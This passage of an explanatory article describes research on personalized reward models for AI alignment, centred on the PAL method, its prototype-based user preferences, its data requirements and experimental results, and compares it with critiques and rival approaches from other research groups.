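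The last step combines these partial measurements into the full M. Each line provides one number, so ten dimensions require at least 55 suitable lines. In a simulation with 80 lines and noisy yes-or-no answers, Wang and colleagues recovered M well with as few as two comparisons per user, given enough users for each line. Recovery remained good when items lay close to the lines, but could fail when they lay further away. These tests used only synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often real films or chatbot answers fall into enough groups this simple.

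### Finding subgroups without labels

Another option is to look for structure among the people. Vinayak made this a central aim of her NSF CAREER award, number CCF 2238876, which also helped fund the 2024 work on one comparison per person. She told UW–Madison that she wanted to learn different models for different subgroups "without knowing who belongs to which subgroup". Large datasets often lack the information that would identify such groups, and a method that doesn't need it could also help protect people's privacy.

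Learning what a group prefers requires knowing who belongs to it, which in turn depends on knowing what the group prefers. Vinayak plans to sort people into groups and fit a model to each group at the same time. Everyone would share some parameters, learned from all the data, while others would be more individual.

In the ten-dimensional example, 100 people with unrelated tastes have 1,000 coordinates in total. If they belong to four groups that each share an ideal point, there are only 40 coordinates to learn, plus each person's membership. Once the groups are known, two well-chosen answers without errors could be enough to place a new person in a group. The impossibility result no longer applies in the same way, because it depends on every new user having a new, unrestricted ideal point.

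This is a kind of clustering, as in Vinayak's thesis, but here no expert can confirm the groups. People's tastes may not form separate groups, and someone halfway between two groups would get poor predictions from either. PAL later relaxed the requirement that each person belong to one group by describing them as a mixture of a few typical preferences.

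## Building a reward model for people who disagree

PAL applies the group's earlier work on distances and ideal points to the outputs of AI models. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues treat training a reward model as learning a shared distance and each user's ideal point. They describe *One for All* and the 2024 paper on limited comparisons as versions of one of their own models, with a simpler map and nothing linking the users' ideal points. Vinayak's CAREER grant, for which she proposed finding subgroups without labels, helped fund the work.

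This account of how the group reached alignment is inferred from the papers. Vinayak's October 2025 talk in Austin about whose preferences count is consistent with it. Vinayak listed all three papers as references for the talk and described the aim as "building mathematical foundations for learning heterogeneous human preferences". Neither the talk's abstract nor the conclusions of the PAL papers discuss wider questions of AI risk or governance.

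### One reward for everybody

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives every output x a single score r(x). The probability that a person chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Of the hundred users from earlier, 70 want short answers and 30 want thorough ones. The model fits their choices best when it scores the short answer about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing it. It then predicts that every user will pick the short answer 70% of the time, though none of them does.

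The formula works with any kind of score, including one based on how close an output is to an ideal point. Chen and colleagues use this to let the score differ from person to person.

### How PAL describes a user

PAL starts from the numbers that an existing AI model uses to represent a prompt and an output. A learned map f, shared by all users, converts them into a new space where ordinary distance should match the way people judge outputs. *One for All* used the grid M for this, but f is usually a small neural network and can also bend the space.

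They also share K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which are typical preference points. What belongs to user i alone is a set of K weights. None can be negative, and they sum to 1. The user's ideal point is the weighted average

aᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

In model A, the simpler of two versions, the score of an output x is the squared distance between f(x) and f(aᵢ). The papers call this a reward, although a lower score is better.

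Suppose there is only one dimension, the map leaves every position unchanged, and the two prototypes are at 0 and 10. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. Offered items at 2 and 6, this user prefers the one at 2, which is at a distance of 1 rather than 3. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has an ideal point at 8 and prefers the item at 6.

But no permitted weights can place a user at 12, which would take weights of −0.2 and 1.2. The nearest available position is 10. PAL would still correctly predict that this user prefers an item at 6 to one at 2, but it would wrongly predict that they prefer 9 to 13. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive, which they leave to future work.

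Training begins with random values. The system takes a batch of comparisons from many users, works out each user's ideal point, predicts their choices, and adjusts the map, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the errors. Everyone's answers affect the map and the prototypes, but only a user's own answers directly determine their weights.

For a new user, PAL learns only the weights and keeps everything else fixed. In the example, someone who chooses 2 over 6 must be below 4, so their second weight is below 0.4. If they then choose 4 over 0, they must be above 2, so the weight is between 0.2 and 0.4. Before the user has answered any questions, PAL can use the average of existing users' weights.

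A fixed ideal point doesn't suit someone who wants one sentence about a train time and a full page about a medical diagnosis. Model B therefore replaces each prototype with a function that turns the prompt into a preferred direction, and scores an output by how closely it aligns with that direction. The user's weights stay the same for every prompt. Chen and colleagues found model B the more reliable default. Model A could compete with it in most settings but often took more engineering.

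### How many answers each user must give

The version of the paper presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, adds a theory of how much data PAL needs. It covers model A with a linear map and items drawn at random from all directions, so it does not extend to the neural networks in the experiments. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, PAL's expected prediction error exceeds that of the best model of the same kind by at most

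√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)),

where D is the number of dimensions, N the number of users and m the number of answers from each.

Once the number of users reaches the order of D², the bound shrinks to √(K/m). The number of answers each person must give then depends on the number of prototypes, whereas the comparable guarantee in *One for All* depends on the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and five prototypes, each person must give on the order of five answers instead of 100. This requires roughly 10,000 users, however, and halving the bound requires four times as many answers from each.

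For a new user, the bound has two parts:

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m).

The first comes from errors in the shared map and prototypes, and only more training users would reduce it. The second shrinks as the new user answers more questions. Both guarantees compare PAL with the best model that has K prototypes, so they guarantee nothing for the user at 12.

Adding prototypes lets the model represent more users' preferences, but each one adds a weight to learn for each user. In the preprint's simulations, using several prototypes instead of one improved accuracy by about seven percentage points when there were enough answers per user. With too few answers, it could make predictions less accurate.

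### Real and assigned disagreement

The experiments look very different depending on whether the disagreement came from people's own choices or from researchers deciding what each user would prefer.

| Test | Preferences | PAL's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with color filters | Assigned | 95.2% | 75.4%, one reward for all |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 images | Users' own | 70.0%, one prototype | 68.0%, PickScore |
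| Reddit summaries, 2024 preprint | Users' own | 59.7%, five prototypes | 59.3%, one prototype; 61.7%, larger rival |
| Reddit summaries, ICLR, known users | Assigned | 92.8% | 91.1%, P-DPO |
| Reddit summaries, ICLR, new users | Assigned | 91.6% | 55.3%, P-DPO |

For the first test, the researchers took Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between two AI-generated images, and split its most active users into two equal groups. They tinted images red or blue and had one group prefer warm tones and the other cold ones. They did not give PAL the group assignments. The 95.2% result shows that PAL can identify two groups from their choices, at least when their preferences are this distinct.

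The second test used the original choices. PickScore, the leading reward model for such images, had trained on many of the test pairs, so the fair comparison uses only the 7,804 pairs that were not in its training data. On those, PAL beat PickScore by two points with 6.3 million learned parameters against 986 million, and it needed one consumer graphics card instead of eight data-center processors. But PAL ran with a single prototype, which gives every user the same preferences, so the result does not show how well PAL handles disagreement.

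On the Reddit summaries in the preprint, going from one prototype to five raised PAL's score by 0.4 points, and going to ten added less. The larger competing method, by Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi, scored two points higher than PAL. It used a language model with about six billion parameters, while PAL learned 594,000 parameters on top of a model with 105 million.

The ICLR version switched to a variant of the Reddit data in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always the shorter one. It compares PAL with P-DPO, the later form of Li and colleagues' method, which trains the language model directly on comparisons instead of building a separate reward model. The 36% advantage for unseen users that the abstract reports for PAL comes from this test. PAL received ten answers from each new user, whereas P-DPO gives all new users one generic profile and so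 could not identify those who preferred short summaries. The comparison shows the value of adapting to new users, but a simple rule divided these users into two types.

Several prototypes helped little when people chose for themselves, and Chen and colleagues blame the way researchers collected the data. Image labelers followed written rules about what makes a picture good. They disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 Pick-a-Pic training pairs that more than one person had labeled, and on none of the 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets. The Reddit project kept only labelers who agreed often enough with the researchers, and a few of them supplied most of the comparisons.

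Such quality control makes sense if the task has a right answer, like a dog's breed. For preferences, it can remove the disagreement PAL is supposed to learn. The explanation is plausible, but data this uniform can't show how much people would have disagreed without the rules. The group has continued to study text-to-image models, and in 2025 it published a paper at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, on evaluating them.

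### Tests by other researchers

The PRISM dataset comes closer to what Chen and colleagues asked for, since its creators designed it to capture differences in people's values. Rezk, Pan and colleagues tested PAL and several rivals on it in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025). A single reward model shared by everyone predicted 77.9% of choices, while the personalized methods, including PAL, predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%.

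Diverse data alone are therefore not enough. Training users in PRISM supplied only about 22 comparisons each on average, and new users about 15. The differences between people may be real but too hard to learn from so few answers, as in the simulations where adding prototypes made the results worse. The test doesn't show whether this or a weakness in the methods explains the result.

On Reddit summaries, PAL scored 87.0%, higher than every other method, while a shared reward model scored 73.7%. Rezk and colleagues describe these preferences as binary and stylistic. Their test used ten training users and 31 new ones, as did the ICLR experiment with assigned length preferences. The result independently supports PAL's ability to find a simple split between users.

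They mainly argue that such accuracy may not matter much. A company can't afford to retrain a chatbot for each user, so they expect it to use the reward model while the chatbot writes, to score possible next words and favor the better ones. A reward model that rates finished answers accurately may be poor at scoring half a sentence.

*LoRe* (2025) resembles PAL but mixes a few basic reward functions instead of a few preference points. On the Reddit data it was less accurate than PAL, at 82.6%. When it was used to steer the language model, the combination still favored the right summary 81% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. Several other personalized methods did worse than the language model alone. Rezk and colleagues report that PAL doesn't support this kind of steering, so it has no score.

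They also had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the titles the researchers had chosen. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost equally good titles. The largest language model did better when shown a few relevant examples than with any reward model, scoring 48.9 rather than about 46 on a measure of word overlap. PAL was not part of this test, so the result is evidence against judging reward models by their accuracy more than against PAL itself.

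*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about benchmark scores as a measure of reward models. Current reward models did poorly on this benchmark too, but their scores correlated strongly with the quality of the text they helped produce. The paper used reward models differently, either to pick the best of several finished answers or to train the language model further. Chen and colleagues propose both uses for PAL. Rezk and colleagues consider the first too slow for personalized chatbots and the second too expensive, so the dispute is partly about what companies will be able to afford.

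The PAL papers don't settle the matter, because their experiments measure how well PAL predicts choices and stop short of generating personalized answers.

### Learning without knowing who answered

PAL requires data showing which choices came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by training a small set of reward functions to reproduce how people split on each comparison. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, then functions with 70% of the total weight should rank it higher. A single function that always picks a winner would be off by at least 30 percentage points. On four datasets, two to four functions matched the splits better than any single function could.

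Halpern and colleagues don't test PAL, but they list it among methods that assign people to groups, and object that these methods rely on a group's preferences staying stable across contexts. The objection is only partly fair to PAL, which can represent a person as a mixture of prototypes and, in model B, lets the prototypes change with the prompt. But a user's weights stay fixed, so PAL would be a poor fit for someone who sides with one prototype on politics and another on cooking.

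Infinitely many different populations can produce the same vote shares, much as in the group's work on one answer per person, so the functions their approach learns need not correspond to any real group of people. The functions also don't show which user wants what. A chatbot could show several answers or let users choose a version. Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in offering only a few versions, since extreme personalization can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

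*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which output has the highest average reward across different types of user. Under a model like Bradley-Terry-Luce, the more strongly someone prefers an answer, the more consistently they choose it. Anonymous votes mix how many people favor an answer with how consistently each of them chooses it, and separating the two requires knowing who cast each vote.

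### The limits of choosing between two

Knowing who gave each answer may still not be enough if people only compare two outputs at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when each user makes a limited number of these comparisons, the underlying preferences can't be identified even with infinitely many users, but they can be identified from rankings of three or more outputs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's preferences for different outputs are correlated, while asking people to choose the best of three can.

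These results don't contradict PAL's guarantees, which concern predicting further choices between pairs. A model can predict those choices well without recovering everything about what people want. Even for prediction, the √(K/m) term remains no matter how many users there are. Triples also worked better than pairs in Vinayak's thesis, though for a different reason.

A choice between two outputs also doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one over the other. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites PAL as a method that handles differences in what people prefer but generally assumes that their preferences are equally strong. PAL's equations allow the link between distance and choice to vary by user, but its training doesn't estimate that variation. MixDPO instead learns a distribution of preference strengths.

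With one language model trained on PRISM, a GPT-4 judge preferred MixDPO's answers to those of a baseline 62.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the same training with a fixed strength. On a more uniform dataset, the same version of MixDPO won 58.2% of the time, while fixed strength won 69.3%. Imai and colleagues did not compare MixDPO with PAL, and they acknowledge that MixDPO doesn't model systematic differences in what people want. The two methods address different parts of the problem, and a reward model could in principle combine them.

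People can also disagree with themselves. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person with conflicting priorities, such as saving the most lives and saving a parent. If an interviewer forces a choice, the answer may be arbitrary, and a learning system can wrongly treat it as a considered preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

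PAL has no separate way to represent such a conflict. If one prototype stands for brief answers and the other for thorough ones, a person torn between them may end up with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. In model A with an unchanged map, PAL would place that person's ideal halfway between the two and predict that they like a medium-length answer best, even though they might like it less than either a brief or a thorough one.
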